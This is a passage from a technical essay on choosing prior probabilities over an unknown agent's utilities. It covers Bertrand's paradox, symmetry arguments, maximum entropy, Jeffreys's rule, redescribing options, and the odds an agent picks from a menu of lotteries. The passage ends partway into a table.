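Philosophers and statisticians have proposed general rules for turning ignorance into probabilities, none of which involves persuasion or shortest paths. If these rules also led to the spherical prior, it would matter little whether one accepts the story of Alice and Betty.

### Bertrand's chords

The oldest of these rules is the *principle of indifference*, which gives events equal probability when we have no reason to think one more likely than another. Shackel (2024), in *Brentano's Solution to Bertrand's Paradox*, regards it as a necessary truth. If you know that a pack of cards is shuffled, it makes no sense to think the king of hearts more likely than the ace of spades.

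The principle works well for rankings, since there are only m! of them. It runs into trouble with continuous quantities, as the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed in the nineteenth century. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circumference. What is the probability that a random chord of the circle is longer than a side of the triangle? Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, goes through Bertrand's three answers:

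- Fix one end of the chord and treat all angles as equally likely. The long chords take up the middle 60 of the 180 degrees, so the probability is 1/3.
- Fix the chord's direction and treat all points on the radius at right angles to it as equally likely. The long chords cross the inner half of the radius, so the probability is 1/2.
- Treat all positions of the chord's midpoint as equally likely. The midpoints of long chords fill a circle with half the radius and a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

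An event has only one probability, so a principle that seemed necessarily true has led to a contradiction. As Shackel puts it, the principle implies that 1/3 = 1/2 = 1/4.

A chord has a direction and a distance r from the centre, measured as a fraction of the radius, and it is long when r is below 1/2. All three methods make every direction equally likely and differ only in the distribution of r. The probability that r is less than x is (2/π)·arcsin x under the first method, x under the second and x² under the third. Similarly, the cube, spherical and simplex priors over three options make every ranking equally likely and differ only in the distribution of t, the position of the middle option between the worst and the best.

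Restricting ourselves to finitely many possibilities doesn't single out one prior. *A Discretization of Bertrand's Paradox* (2026) constructs a version of the paradox in which one chooses uniformly from a finite set of actual chords. The same problem arises with preferences. If an agent gives each of three holidays a whole-number score from 0 to 10, there are 1,331 possible lists of scores, but if it divides 10 points among them, there are only 66. As the scores become finer, the uniform prior over these lists approaches the cube prior in the first case and the simplex prior in the second.

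One could also try to be indifferent between the methods and average over all of them. *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox* (2026) recounts Shackel's objection that such an average needs a probability distribution over the methods. There are infinitely many of these distributions and no uniform one, so the paradox arises again when we choose one. *Are quantum measurements universal?* (2026) proves that the average is unique once we have a measure of size, but also that indifference on its own "cannot produce a notion of size out of nothing".

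For example, if we divide the range of t, from 0 to 1, into 100 equal steps and assign random probabilities to them by a method that favours no step, each step gets 1/100 on average. This gives the cube prior. If we instead divide the 60-degree arc for one ranking into 100 equal angles, the same procedure gives the spherical prior.

So an observer needs a notion of size before applying the principle of indifference to t. Durand and colleagues get one from assumptions about how preferences change, but those assumptions don't follow from ignorance about the agent.

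### Symmetries of the problem

The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued in *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973) that Bertrand's question has a single answer. The question doesn't specify the circle's orientation, size or position, so Jaynes required the answer to stay the same when any of these change.

As Drory reconstructs the argument, the first requirement makes all directions equally likely. The second, which relates the circle to a smaller one inside it, implies that r is less than x with probability x^q for some positive number q. For the third, Jaynes imagined throwing long straws at a circle on the floor. If we shift the circle slightly, each straw generally cuts it at a different distance from the centre, and the distribution of these distances stays the same only if q = 1. The probability of a long chord is then 1/2. Jaynes also threw real straws, and the results were consistent with this.

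Drory shows that the same three requirements can also produce the other two answers. Suppose we instead throw darts, each marking the midpoint of a chord. Shifting the circle changes the chord but not its midpoint, so the third requirement gives q = 2 and a probability of 1/4. If we spin a needle twice, once to pick a point on the circumference and once to pick the chord's direction from there, we get 1/3. Drory concludes that we have to choose a procedure before we can express the symmetries mathematically.

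The observer knows of no procedure that produced the agent's preferences, but can still ask which transformations of the utility space leave the problem unchanged and whether those transformations are enough to determine a prior.

A general theorem covers when other principles of ignorance pick the same prior. If a *compact* group of transformations can carry any point of a space to any other, exactly one probability measure on the space stays the same under the whole group. A group is compact if, roughly, its members can't become more and more extreme and it contains all its own limits. The rotations of a sphere form a compact group, but stretches don't, because we can always stretch further.

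The proof uses the fact that every compact group has a uniform distribution, called the *Haar measure*. Combining a random draw from it with any fixed member of the group gives another draw from the same distribution. If we apply a randomly drawn transformation to some starting preference, the result has a distribution we can call ν. ν is the same for every starting preference, because changing the starting preference only adds a fixed transformation before the random one. No member of the group changes ν, because applying a fixed transformation after the random one also gives a draw from the Haar measure.

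Suppose a prior μ also stays the same under every transformation in the group. If we draw a preference from μ and apply a random transformation to it, the result has distribution μ, because no transformation changes μ. The result also has distribution ν, because applying a random transformation to any preference gives ν. So μ and ν are the same.

*Defusing Bertrand's paradox* uses Haar measure to state the principle of indifference. It interprets Bertrand's paradox as a proof that describing the same outcomes differently can change their probabilities.

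Relabellings of the options form a compact group, but with three or more options they can't map every preference to every other. Rotations can, and the spherical prior is the only one they leave unchanged. So Jaynes's approach gives the spherical prior if rotations are symmetries of the observer's problem.

### Are rotations symmetries?

Relabelling the holidays turns every lottery into a lottery, but most rotations don't. If we rotate the triangle of lotteries by 10 degrees about its centre, a sure trip to Amsterdam becomes a 99% chance of Amsterdam, a 10.5% chance of Bangkok and a −9.5% chance of Cardiff, which is not a lottery. Any transformation that maps the set of lotteries onto itself and preserves mixtures must map corners to corners, so it is a relabelling. If the set of lotteries is part of the problem, Jaynes's approach therefore leads only to neutrality.

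We could look at swaps between lotteries instead. This adds reversal, because the opposite of a swap is the swap back, but it adds no other rotations.

Swanson (2025), in *The Principles of Probability*, reaches a similarly modest result from formal logic. Under Swanson's version of the principle of indifference, if exchanging some symbols of a formal language leaves everything we know unchanged, a statement must have the same probability before and after the exchange. Swanson shows that exchangeability is a special case. The names of the holidays are symbols we can exchange, so this version supports neutrality. It supports nothing more, because exchanging names never changes t.

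One could reply that only the directions of swaps matter to an agent. A small enough swap in any direction is possible, so perhaps we should ignore the edges of the triangle. Rotations then qualify as symmetries, but so do all other invertible linear maps of the utility vectors with sum 0. For example, we can double these vectors' components along one direction and adjust the swaps to match. Every agent still accepts the same swaps, under their new descriptions.

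Infinitely many priors stay the same under relabelling, but none stays the same under this larger group of maps. Repeating a stretch many times moves almost every preference towards one of two opposite points, so an unchanged prior would have to put all its probability on preferences that the stretch doesn't move. But we can stretch in other directions too, and no preference stays fixed under all the stretches.

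Requiring the group to be compact would exclude the stretches. Suppose the observer asks for a compact group of linear maps that includes the relabellings and can carry any preference to any other. We can average the dot product over the group to get an inner product that no member changes. This inner product treats the options alike, so it must be a multiple of the ordinary dot product, by the argument at the end of the proof of Theorem 5. Every map in the group is therefore a rotation or a reflection, apart from an irrelevant change of scale, and the group leaves only the spherical prior unchanged.

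This argument works even for three options, where Theorem 5 fails, but it assumes that the maps are linear. With three options, we could slide every preference the same distance along the edges of the cube. These slides also form a compact group that can carry any preference to any other, and they map the set of agents who accept one swap onto the set who accept another. The prior they leave unchanged is the cube prior. This is Drory's problem again, because two different groups could each count as the rotations of the utility space.

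With four options, relabelling and reversal together give 48 transformations of the sphere. If a neutral prior stays the same under even one rotation that isn't among them, it must be the spherical prior, because the only larger closed group of rotations and reflections that contains these 48 is the full group.

In some problems, rotations are symmetries. Suppose an agent on an open plain wants to get as far as possible in one unknown compass direction. Its utility for walking a mile in a given direction is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the one it wants. If we turn the map, every possible walk becomes another possible walk, so we have no reason to consider one direction more likely than another. If the agent can only take one of three roads, 120 degrees apart, its utilities for them have exactly the distribution given by the spherical prior.

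The three roads are a selection from a full circle of possible walks, but as far as the observer knows, holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff don't come from a similar circle.

Full rotation symmetry also has a more technical problem when there are four options, because the utility space is then an ordinary sphere. Goodsell and Nebel (2025), in *Symmetry, Invariance, and Imprecise Probability*, start from a 1947 theorem by Raphael Robinson. One can divide the surface of a sphere into four sets A, B, C and D so that one rotation turns B into everything outside A, and another turns C into everything outside D. If rotations preserve probability, B must be as probable as B, C and D together, so C and D have probability 0. By the same reasoning, A and B have probability 0, so the whole sphere has probability 0 instead of 1.

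The usual response is to assign probabilities only to sets with a well-defined area, which Robinson's sets don't have. This is enough for bets on an agent's choices, because any finite list of choices between lotteries picks out a region bounded by arcs of great circles, and such regions have a well-defined area. But Goodsell and Nebel think there is much less reason to accept the symmetry principle once we restrict it in this way. Neutrality needs no such restriction, because we can always average a probability assignment over finitely many relabellings.

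### Rotations and independent utilities

One might hope to support the spherical prior by combining rotation symmetry with independent utilities. By the Herschel–Maxwell theorem, the two together force the utilities to be normally distributed. To see why, suppose each utility has the same continuous, positive density f, and the joint density depends only on the length of the utility vector. For any two of the utilities, x and y, with the rest set to 0, this means that

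f(x)·f(y) = f(0)·f(√(x² + y²)).

Let h(x²) = ln(f(x)/f(0)). Taking logarithms then gives h(x²) + h(y²) = h(x² + y²). A continuous function that turns sums into sums in this way is just multiplication by a constant, so h(x²) = −ax² and

f(x) = f(0)·e^(−ax²).

The constant a must be positive, since otherwise the total probability would be infinite. This is a normal density with mean 0.

A prior over preferences doesn't need the independence assumption, though. Rotation symmetry already makes every direction equally likely, and the agent's preferences depend only on the direction. Adding independence determines the distribution of the vectors' lengths, which has no effect on preferences.

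The theorem also gives no reason to accept rotation symmetry. John Herschel used the argument in 1850 for errors in measuring a position, and James Clerk Maxwell used it in 1860 for the velocities of gas molecules. In those problems the directions of the axes are arbitrary, but each axis of a utility vector corresponds to a particular option. Rotating two of these axes by 45 degrees replaces u₁ and u₂ with (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and (u₂ − u₁)/√2, neither of which is the utility of an option.

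### Maximum entropy

Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, hoped to make priors less arbitrary with the principle of maximum entropy. The *entropy* of a probability density p is

−∫ p(x) ln p(x) dx,

which is higher when the probability is more spread out. The principle recommends the density with the highest entropy among those that fit what the observer knows.

If the observer knows only the range of x, entropy is highest when ln p(x) is constant. If the mean is also known, ln p(x) has the form a − bx, and if the variance is known too, it has the form a − bx − cx². When these constraints apply to each utility separately, the whole vector has the highest entropy if the utilities are drawn independently, because any dependence between them lowers the entropy.

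| What the observer fixes for each utility | Density with the highest entropy | Resulting prior over preferences |
|---|---|---|
| It lies between 0 and 1 | Uniform | Cube |
| It is nonnegative and has a given mean | Exponential | Simplex |
| It has a given mean and variance | Normal | Spherical |

All three of our priors are therefore maximum-entropy priors. The particular mean and variance don't matter, as long as they are the same for every option.

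This would help if the observer knew that one of these constraints was true. A physicist might know the average energy of the molecules in a gas. But the vectors (0, 1, 3) and (5, 7, 11) represent the same preferences, and their entries average 4/3 and 23/3. The observer can't find out which average is correct by learning more about the agent, because both vectors fit the agent's preferences. A constraint on the utilities is a choice of how to write them down, and the principle gives a different prior for each choice.

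We could instead apply the principle of maximum entropy directly to preferences. But the entropy of a continuous distribution depends on how we measure size, so we first have to choose a reference measure. Without further constraints, the distribution with the highest entropy is the reference measure itself.

Durand and colleagues use entropy in this way, with the uniform measure on the sphere as their reference. They subtract the mean from each voter's utility vector and scale the result to length 1. They recommend the von Mises–Fisher distribution when a researcher knows only the average of these scaled vectors, because it has the highest entropy for that average. Any neutral prior has an average of 0, and the von Mises–Fisher distribution with average 0 is the uniform measure. This extends their framework consistently, but it isn't a separate argument for the sphere, since the uniform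 measure on the sphere was already the reference.

### Jeffreys's rule

Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule that avoids this dependence on how we write the utilities down. It looks at how much an observation could reveal about an unknown quantity. Suppose an agent will answer a yes-or-no question, and says yes with probability P(t). The *Fisher information* about t is

I(t) = P′(t)² / (P(t)(1 − P(t))),

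where P′(t) is the rate at which P changes with t. Jeffreys's rule makes the prior density proportional to √I(t). If we describe the agent by an angle instead of t, the information changes by exactly the right factor, so the rule gives the same prior. This is a real advantage over maximum entropy.

The rule doesn't work directly for a perfect expected-utility maximiser. Suppose we already know how the agent ranks the three holidays, and we offer it a choice between the middle one for certain and a gamble that gives the best with probability p and otherwise the worst. It takes the middle holiday whenever t is above p, so P jumps from 0 to 1 and has no rate of change there. We have to assume that the agent sometimes makes mistakes. Let it take the middle holiday with probability

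P(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−10(t − p))),

so that when t is 0.1 above p, it makes the better choice 73% of the time.

The information then peaks at t = p, where the agent is most undecided. If we plan to ask a single question with p = 0.5, Jeffreys's prior gives a 50% chance that t exceeds 1/2. The chance is 88% with p = 0.9 and 12% with p = 0.1. The prior changes with the question we plan to ask, even though we learn nothing about the agent by choosing a question.

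Asking a wider range of questions gives more familiar priors. If we draw p uniformly between 0 and 1 and make mistakes very rare, the information is almost the same for every t, and the rule gives the cube prior. If we instead draw p with a density proportional to 1/(1 + p)⁴, again with very rare mistakes, the rule gives the simplex prior. We can also scale the utility vectors to sum 0 and length 1, offer swaps of equal length in uniformly random directions, and let the chance of a mistake depend only on how much expected utility is at stake. Every preference is then equally easy to detect, and the rule gives the spherical prior.

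So Jeffreys's rule replaces the choice of a prior with a choice of questions. A statistician who has already designed an experiment may be happy with that, but it is a strange result for someone who wants to describe what they know about an agent, particularly if they have no idea what choices the agent will face.

### Doing without a single prior

Liu's *How to be indifferent* defends the principle of indifference against cases like Bertrand's by relating them to a broader dispute about rationality. Permissivists think the same evidence can sometimes make more than one set of probabilities fully rational, and impermissivists think it never does. Liu argues that both sides already face a general challenge of this kind, and can answer Bertrand's cases the same way they answer others. If so, a permissivist can accept that one observer uses the cube prior and another uses the spherical prior.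 An impermissivist must say that at most one of these priors is right, but would still need a reason to favour either.

A more radical option is to deny that any probability distribution represents ignorance. Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, argues that someone in complete ignorance has the same degree of belief in an outcome as in each of the more specific outcomes that make it up. They would believe "the agent likes Amsterdam best" as much as "the agent likes Amsterdam best and Bangkok second". A neutral prior without ties assigns them probabilities 1/3 and 1/6, so on Norton's view even a neutral prior goes beyond complete ignorance.

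A middle position seems to fit our observer better. Epstein and Seo (2010), in *Symmetry of evidence without evidence of symmetry*, discuss a coin that different people toss in turn. We may have no reason to distinguish between their ways of tossing it and still not know that the tosses are all alike. To represent the difference, Epstein and Seo use a set of probability distributions and value each bet by its lowest expected value over the set.

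An observer could do the same with the utility space by keeping every neutral prior without ties. Under all these priors, a bet that pays £1 if Bangkok is the agent's favourite is worth about 33p. But the probability that the walker with a known ranking takes the umbrella varies across these priors and can have any value, so by this rule a £1 bet that the walker takes it and a £1 bet that the walker leaves it are both worth nothing.

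## Does the prior survive a redescription of the options?

Even an observer who keeps every neutral prior values a £1 bet on Bangkok at 33p only because the list has three holidays. Neutrality is a condition on a list of options, and Durand and colleagues take the list as given. But one travel company might sell Bangkok as a single holiday while another sells Bangkok by day flight and Bangkok by night flight as two, and the agent's tastes are the same whichever brochure the observer reads.

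### Removing an option

Suppose an observer has a prior over an agent's utilities for four holidays, and the airline then cancels one of them, Dublin. Ignoring Dublin's entry in every utility vector leaves a prior over utilities for the other three. If the cancellation has nothing to do with the agent's tastes, this should be the prior the observer would have chosen for a list without Dublin.

The spherical prior passes this test with four or more options because the utilities that remain after a deletion are still independent and normal. *Limiting Probability Measures* (2019) derives the uniform measure on a sphere of any dimension from independent normal draws.

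With four options, we can also see this on a globe. The agent that cares only about getting Dublin is at the north pole, and its opposite is at the south pole. Ignoring Dublin moves every other preference along its meridian to the equator, where Dublin is exactly as good as the average of the other three holidays. An even spread over the globe gives equal ranges of longitude equal probability, so it becomes an even spread around the equator.

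Every prior with independent utilities passes too, because deleting one of several independent draws does not affect the others. The test therefore doesn't distinguish between the cube, simplex and spherical priors, but some recipes for neutral priors fail it. Suppose a modeller always spaces the utilities evenly and puts them in random order, using 0, 1 and 2 for three options and 0, 1, 2 and 3 for four. Deleting one of the four options leaves 0, 1 and 3 a quarter of the time, and 0, 2 and 3 another quarter. The walker with a known ranking takes the umbrella if the middle outcome is more than 0.4 of the way from the worst to the best. If the modeller starts with three options, the walker is certain to take it. If the modeller starts with four and deletes one, the probability is only 3/4, because 0, 1 and 3 puts the middle outcome a third of the way up.

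If the list can grow without limit, the test comes close to requiring independence. By de Finetti's theorem, the utilities on an infinite list are exchangeable only if one could produce them by choosing a distribution at random and then drawing each utility from it independently. The equal mixture of the simplex prior and its mirror image has this form.

### Entering an option twice

Listing Bangkok by day flight and Bangkok by night flight separately gives four options. Under any neutral prior without ties, the chance that Amsterdam is the agent's favourite falls from 1/3 to 1/4, while the chance that some version of Bangkok is the favourite rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

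This doesn't contradict the removal test. If we delete the night flight, Amsterdam is again the best of the remaining three with probability 1/3. With the night flight included, its chance is 1/4, which is right if the two flights differ as much as the cities do. But if the agent hardly cares when it flies, Amsterdam's chance should stay at about 1/3. An observer can get that answer by making the two Bangkok utilities nearly equal, but then the prior over the four options is no longer neutral, because swapping Amsterdam with the night flight would change it. So the observer has to decide which entries count as separate options before applying neutrality, and an observer who knows nothing about the agent's tastes has no basis for deciding.

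Reasoning from indifference generally depends on how we divide up the possibilities. In *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, Halpern and Koller ask how likely an object we know nothing about is to be colourful. If "colourful" is the only property in our vocabulary, symmetry suggests 1/2. But suppose colourful means red, blue or green, and we have a separate yes-or-no property for each colour. Seven of the eight combinations make the object colourful, so the answer becomes 7/8. In another example, we learn that half of all birds fly. Maximum entropy then gives a probability of 1/2 that something is a bird if our basic terms are "bird" and "flies". If they are "bird" and "flying bird", the probability is 2/3, because this vocabulary distinguishes only three cases and two of them are birds.

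Halpern and Koller prove that if a method ignores irrelevant information and its answers never depend on the vocabulary, it can conclude little beyond what follows logically from the premises. As a compromise, they propose that the answers stay the same only under a limited class of vocabulary changes. Our observer would then have to decide which redescriptions of the holidays should make no difference. *Typical Worlds* (2019), which discusses indifference in quantum mechanics, observes that the division people find natural often depends on their interests. For example, an airline may count the two flights as different products, while a tourist board counts one destination.

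Walley (1996), in *Learning about a Bag of Marbles*, proposes the principle that inferences from observations should not depend on how we divide up the possible outcomes. Walley's example is predicting the colour of the next marble from a bag when we don't know which colours are possible. Objective Bayesian methods violate the principle, so Walley replaces the single prior with a set of priors. Before the first draw, the probability of red can be anything from 0 to 1. After ten draws, four of them red, it lies between 4/11 and 5/11 on one standard setting, however many other colours we list. An observer who has seen none of the agent's choices is in the same position as someone who has drawn no marbles, and on this approach would have to give up even the 33p.

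Copying every option equally often is less harmful. *Pairwise Choice Markov Chains* (2016) describes an example by Yellott, in which a person chooses among k identical servings each of coffee, tea and milk. The chance that the person picks coffee shouldn't depend on k. Yellott studied models in which every item has its own independent random utility. With at least three kinds of drink, the chance stays the same for every k only if the utilities follow the double-exponential distribution (the distribution of minus the logarithm of an exponential random variable), so normal utilities do not have this property.

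A neutral prior treats all the drinks alike, so coffee is the favourite with probability 1/3 whatever k is. Preferences between gambles can still change. If the agent takes the best of the k copies, the utility of coffee is the highest of k draws. For double-exponential draws, the highest has the same distribution as a single draw plus ln k, and adding ln k to every drink's utility doesn't affect preferences. Other distributions change shape. As k grows, the cube prior approaches the mirror image of the simplex prior, and the chance that the middle drink's utility is more than halfway from the worst to the best rises from 50% to 67%. The spherical and simplex priors both approach the double-exponential prior, under which that chance is 42%.

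### Dividing an option by chance

The agent might not get to choose the version. A week in Bangkok could turn out dry or wet, and what the company sells is really a lottery over the two. If an option leads to n detailed outcomes with fixed probabilities w₁, …, wₙ and utilities x₁, …, xₙ, its own utility is the weighted average

w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ.

Suppose the utilities of all the detailed outcomes are independent normal numbers with standard deviation 1. Multiplying a number by w multiplies its variance by w², and the variances of independent numbers add up. So the option's utility is normal with standard deviation

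√(w₁² + … + wₙ²).

This is 0.71 for two equally likely outcomes, 0.91 for a 90:10 split and 0.1 for a hundred equally likely outcomes.

Now suppose we divide Bangkok into a dry week and a wet week, equally likely, and leave Amsterdam and Cardiff whole. The spherical prior over the four outcomes is neutral, but the prior it implies for the three holidays is not. Bangkok is the best holiday with probability 30.4%, and the other two with probability 34.8% each. With a hundred equally likely kinds of week, Bangkok is the best 25.2% of the time and in the middle about half the time, because good and bad outcomes tend to cancel. So dividing Bangkok in two lowers its chance of being the best from 1/3 to 30.4% when the weather determines the version, but raises it to 1/2 when the agent chooses the version.

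Conversely, an observer who starts out neutral between the three holidays must give Bangkok the same spread of utility as the others. This requires assuming either that the utility of a dry or wet week there is more variable than that of Amsterdam, or that the two kinds of week tend to be good or bad together. Either assumption breaks neutrality between the four outcomes.

Neutrality can hold at both levels if all the options divide in the same way. Every standard deviation then shrinks by the same factor, which doesn't affect preferences. With normal utilities, only the sum of the squared probabilities has to match, so an even split in two has the same effect as a split into parts with probabilities 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

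### Many small parts

Averaging also gives an argument for the spherical prior that Durand and colleagues do not make. Suppose every option divides into n equally likely outcomes, and the utilities of all these outcomes are independent draws from one distribution with finite variance. By the central limit theorem, if we shift and rescale each option's utility, its distribution becomes approximately normal as n grows. Shifting and rescaling all the utilities together does not change preferences. The prior over the options therefore approaches the spherical prior, whatever distribution we started with.

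With exponential utilities, the chance that the middle of three options lies more than halfway from the worst to the best is 33.3% when each option has one part, as under the simplex prior. It rises to 38.3% when each option has two parts, 44.8% when it has ten and 48.4% when it has a hundred.

The argument doesn't need a metric or a story about persuasion, and it works for three options, where Theorem 5 fails. But it relies heavily on the parts being independent, and the possible weeks in Bangkok may not be, since someone who hates heat may dislike all of them. Suppose each outcome's utility is the sum of a component shared by all outcomes in that city and a component of its own, both with standard deviation 1. Averaging a hundred outcomes reduces the standard deviation of the individual part to 0.1 but leaves that of the city part at 1. If the city components are uniform, the result is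 close to the cube prior, and averaging more outcomes brings it closer. The central limit theorem supports the spherical prior only if an option's value comes from many separate things of similar importance.

### If no split may matter

We could instead require the prior over the three holidays to stay the same however we divide any of them, even if we leave the others whole. If utilities are independent, the weighted average of the parts' utilities must then have the same distribution as the utility of an undivided option. Durand and colleagues do not discuss this requirement, but it has a definite solution.

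The *characteristic function* φ(s) of a random number X is the average value of e^(isX), where i is the square root of −1, and it determines the distribution of X. Adding independent numbers multiplies their characteristic functions. For a split with weights w and 1 − w, the requirement is therefore

φ(s) = φ(ws) · φ((1 − w)s).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Since this holds for every w between 0 and 1, ln φ must turn sums of positive numbers into sums, as the function h did in the Herschel–Maxwell theorem. It is therefore multiplication by a constant for positive s, and the only solutions are

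φ(s) = e^(iμs − γ|s|).

This is the characteristic function of the *Cauchy distribution* with centre μ and width γ. (If γ is 0, the agent is totally indifferent.) The normal and Cauchy distributions are *stable*, meaning that weighted sums of independent draws keep the same shape. For normal draws, the squares of the widths add up, so averaging narrows the distribution. For Cauchy draws, the widths themselves add up, and since the weights in a lottery sum to 1, averaging leaves the width unchanged.

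A Cauchy number with centre 0 and width 1 is the tangent of an angle drawn uniformly between −90 and 90 degrees. Very large values are fairly common, and about one draw in 157 is more than 100 away from zero. The distribution has no finite variance, so the central limit theorem doesn't apply, and dividing every option into many parts leaves the prior unchanged.

With three options, the position t of the middle one has density

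−(3/π²) · ( ln t / (1 − t) + ln(1 − t) / t ),

which grows without limit near 0 and 1. The chance that t exceeds 3/4 is 28.4%, compared with 25% under the cube prior and 23.2% under the spherical prior. The walker takes the umbrella with probability 58%, so the bet that has followed us from the start hardly changes.

The difference is much larger when there are many options. We can measure it by squaring each utility's deviation from the agent's average and finding the largest square's share of the total. Under the Cauchy prior, this share averages about 63%, however many options there are. Under the spherical prior with 100 options, it averages about 8%. The Cauchy prior thus favours agents who care about almost nothing except getting or avoiding one option.

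That is a lot to conclude from not knowing how finely to divide the options. The requirement also seems too strong. If Bangkok really is a lottery over a hundred unrelated outcomes and Amsterdam is a single outcome, Bangkok is less likely than Amsterdam to be the best or worst option, and an observer who knows this should take it into account. Under the Cauchy prior, the division makes no difference because one extreme outcome often dominates the average. The requirement is more plausible for an observer who has no idea how finely each holiday divides, but that observer could also spread probability over several ways of dividing them.

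### Infinitely many options

If every outcome can be divided further without end, there may be no finite list to start from, and the spherical prior has no direct counterpart on an infinite list. Doan and O'Dorney (2025), in *An explicit formula for the limit of the heat kernel measures*, give a short proof that no probability measure on an infinite-dimensional sphere stays the same under rotation. Under such a measure, the square of every coordinate would have the same average, c. These averages must add up to the squared radius, which is finite, so c is 0. Every coordinate would then be 0 with probability 1, which is impossible for a point on the sphere.

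The proof uses rotations only to show that the averages are equal, and swapping two options is enough to show that. So even neutrality is impossible if infinitely many utilities must have squares that sum to 1. Mathematicians usually work with a limit of finite cases instead. *Asymptotic Behaviour for Isotropic Pearson Random Walks* (2026), for example, studies how the length of its random walk behaves as the number of dimensions grows, since the walk cannot be defined in infinitely many dimensions.

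Letting the radius grow gives a more useful limit. As Doan and O'Dorney recount, if a sphere in N dimensions has radius √N, any fixed, finite set of coordinates of a uniformly drawn point approaches a set of independent standard normal variables as N increases. *Does there exist the Lebesgue measure in the infinite-dimensional space?* presents this as a way to introduce the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution in physics. The same holds for any fixed, finite set of utilities under the spherical prior as the number of options grows, because the condition that all the utilities sum to 0 matters less.

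A modeller can therefore give an endless list of options independent normal utilities, and every finite selection from it will follow the spherical prior. But independent uniform or exponential utilities work equally well on an endless list, so this is no reason to choose normal ones. An agent with normal utilities over an endless list also has no favourite option, because the utilities have no upper limit. Distances between agents become uninformative as the list grows. The correlation between two independently drawn agents over m options has standard deviation 1/√(m − 1), which is 0.01 for 10,001 options, so nearly all pairs are about 90 degrees apart.

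### Savage's small worlds

Leonard Savage faced a related problem in his theory of rational choice. Modica (1991), in *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models*, quotes his idealisation that a person has only one decision to make, how to live. Actual decisions take place in small worlds, which ignore some distinctions made in a larger world. Savage hoped that small decisions would have the same structure as the grand decision about how to live. He gave an account of when they do, but found it unsatisfactory because nobody could check it "without taking the grand world much too seriously".

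If we know an expected-utility maximiser's utility function, we can move from a fine description of its options (a grand world) to a coarser one (a small world) without changing its choices, by giving each coarse option the average utility of its finer outcomes. Our observer has only a prior over utility functions, and averaging generally turns a neutral prior into one that isn't neutral. A finest list of outcomes would solve this, because we could adopt a neutral prior over that list and derive every other prior from it. Savage doubted that such a list exists, though Gallow still uses the distinction between small and grand worlds in reasoning about Sia.

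Modica instead starts from the agent's own description of the decision. The agent suspects that this description leaves something out, so it values an act that seems to guarantee a very good outcome slightly less than the outcome itself, and an act that seems to guarantee a very bad one slightly more. Averaging over hidden details likewise moves Bangkok's utility towards the middle. In Modica's model, the size of the shift depends on how far the agent trusts its description, so an observer would need to know something about that trust as well as the agent's tastes.

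Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, regards small worlds as frameworks that people construct to make judgements. An expected-utility analysis is then an argument by analogy with a gambler in a game of chance, and the analogy may be good or bad. On this view, the list of options is part of the argument, and whoever uses a neutral prior has to defend the list too. The list is easier to defend in an election, where the ballot supplies it, than for an unknown agent that might care about distinctions the observer has never thought of.

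## How far do predictions about an unknown agent depend on the prior?

Suppose the list of options is settled and the observer has to predict which one the agent will choose. Most of the bets so far have been on a choice between two lotteries, such as taking or leaving the umbrella, and the cube and spherical priors gave almost the same odds for those. Real agents usually have more options. With three lotteries, a gamble can be more likely than average to be chosen under one prior and less likely under another.

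### The odds on a menu

A *menu* is a finite set of lotteries from which the agent picks one. The chance that the agent picks a given lottery is the prior probability of the region of the utility space where that lottery is the agent's favorite on the menu.

Gul and Pesendorfer identify several properties that these odds must have if ties have probability zero. For example, the agent never picks a mixture of other lotteries on the menu, because at least one of those lotteries is as good. The odds also don't change if we mix every lottery on the menu with one further lottery in the same proportion.

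Any two different priors give different odds on at least one menu. Gul and Pesendorfer prove this for a finite list of options, and Ma (2018), in *Random Expected Utility Theory with a Continuum of Prizes*, extends it to a continuous range of money prizes. We still need to find out which menus our priors disagree about, and by how much.

Under the spherical prior, there is a simple rule for three lotteries. Treat each lottery as a point whose coordinates are its probabilities, so that the lotteries L, M and N form a triangle. The agent likes L best when swapping it for either of the others would lower its expected utility:

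u·(M − L) < 0 and u·(N − L) < 0.

Only the component of u in the plane of the triangle affects these two products, and under the spherical prior it is equally likely to point in any direction in that plane. Each inequality holds when this component is more than 90 degrees from one of the two sides that meet at L, which allows a half-circle of directions. If the sides meet at an angle of θ degrees, one half-circle is turned by θ relative to the other, so they overlap over 180 − θ degrees. The chance that L is best is therefore

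(180 − θ)/360.

The angles of a triangle sum to 180 degrees, so the three chances sum to 1. Three sure options form an equilateral triangle, so each has a 120/360 = 1/3 chance of being best. As L moves toward a point between M and N, its angle approaches 180 degrees and its chance approaches 0, as Gul and Pesendorfer's result about mixtures requires. Mixing all three lotteries with a fourth shrinks the triangle but keeps its angles, so the chances don't change.

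### A gamble against two sure things

Now suppose the agent can choose option 1 for certain, option 2 for certain, or a 50–50 gamble between options 3 and 4. If the third choice were also a sure option, every neutral prior without ties would give it a 1/3 chance of being best. We can compare this with the gamble's chance of being best under each prior.

For the spherical prior, the lotteries are the points (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, ½, ½). The squared distance between the two sure options is 2, and the gamble's squared distance from each is 1.5. The cosine of the angle at the gamble is (1.5 + 1.5 − 2)/(2 × 1.5) = 1/3, so the angle is 70.5 degrees. By the rule above, the gamble is best with probability 30.4%, the same as for Bangkok with its dry and wet weeks.

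For the other priors, let x be the gamble's expected utility, which is the average of two independent draws. The gamble is best when both sure options have utilities below x.

- Under the cube prior, this has probability x² for a given x. Since x has mean 1/2 and variance 1/24, the average of x² is 1/4 + 1/24 = 7/24, or 29.2%.
- Under the Cauchy prior, the average of two draws has the same distribution as a single draw, so the gamble is best with probability 1/3.
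- Under the simplex prior, the utilities are exponential and the probability for a given x is (1 − e⁻ˣ)². The average of e⁻ˣ is (2/3)² and the average of e⁻²ˣ is (1/2)², which gives 1 − 2·(4/9) + 1/4 = 13/36, or 36.1%.

So an observer with the cube or spherical prior expects the agent to pick the gamble less often than it would pick a third sure option in its place, while an observer with the simplex prior expects it to pick the gamble more often. The gap grows if we spread the gamble over more options. With very many equally likely outcomes, the gamble's expected utility is almost certain to be close to the mean of the distribution, so the gamble is best when both sure options fall below the mean.

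| Prior | Gamble over two options is best | Gamble over very many options is best |
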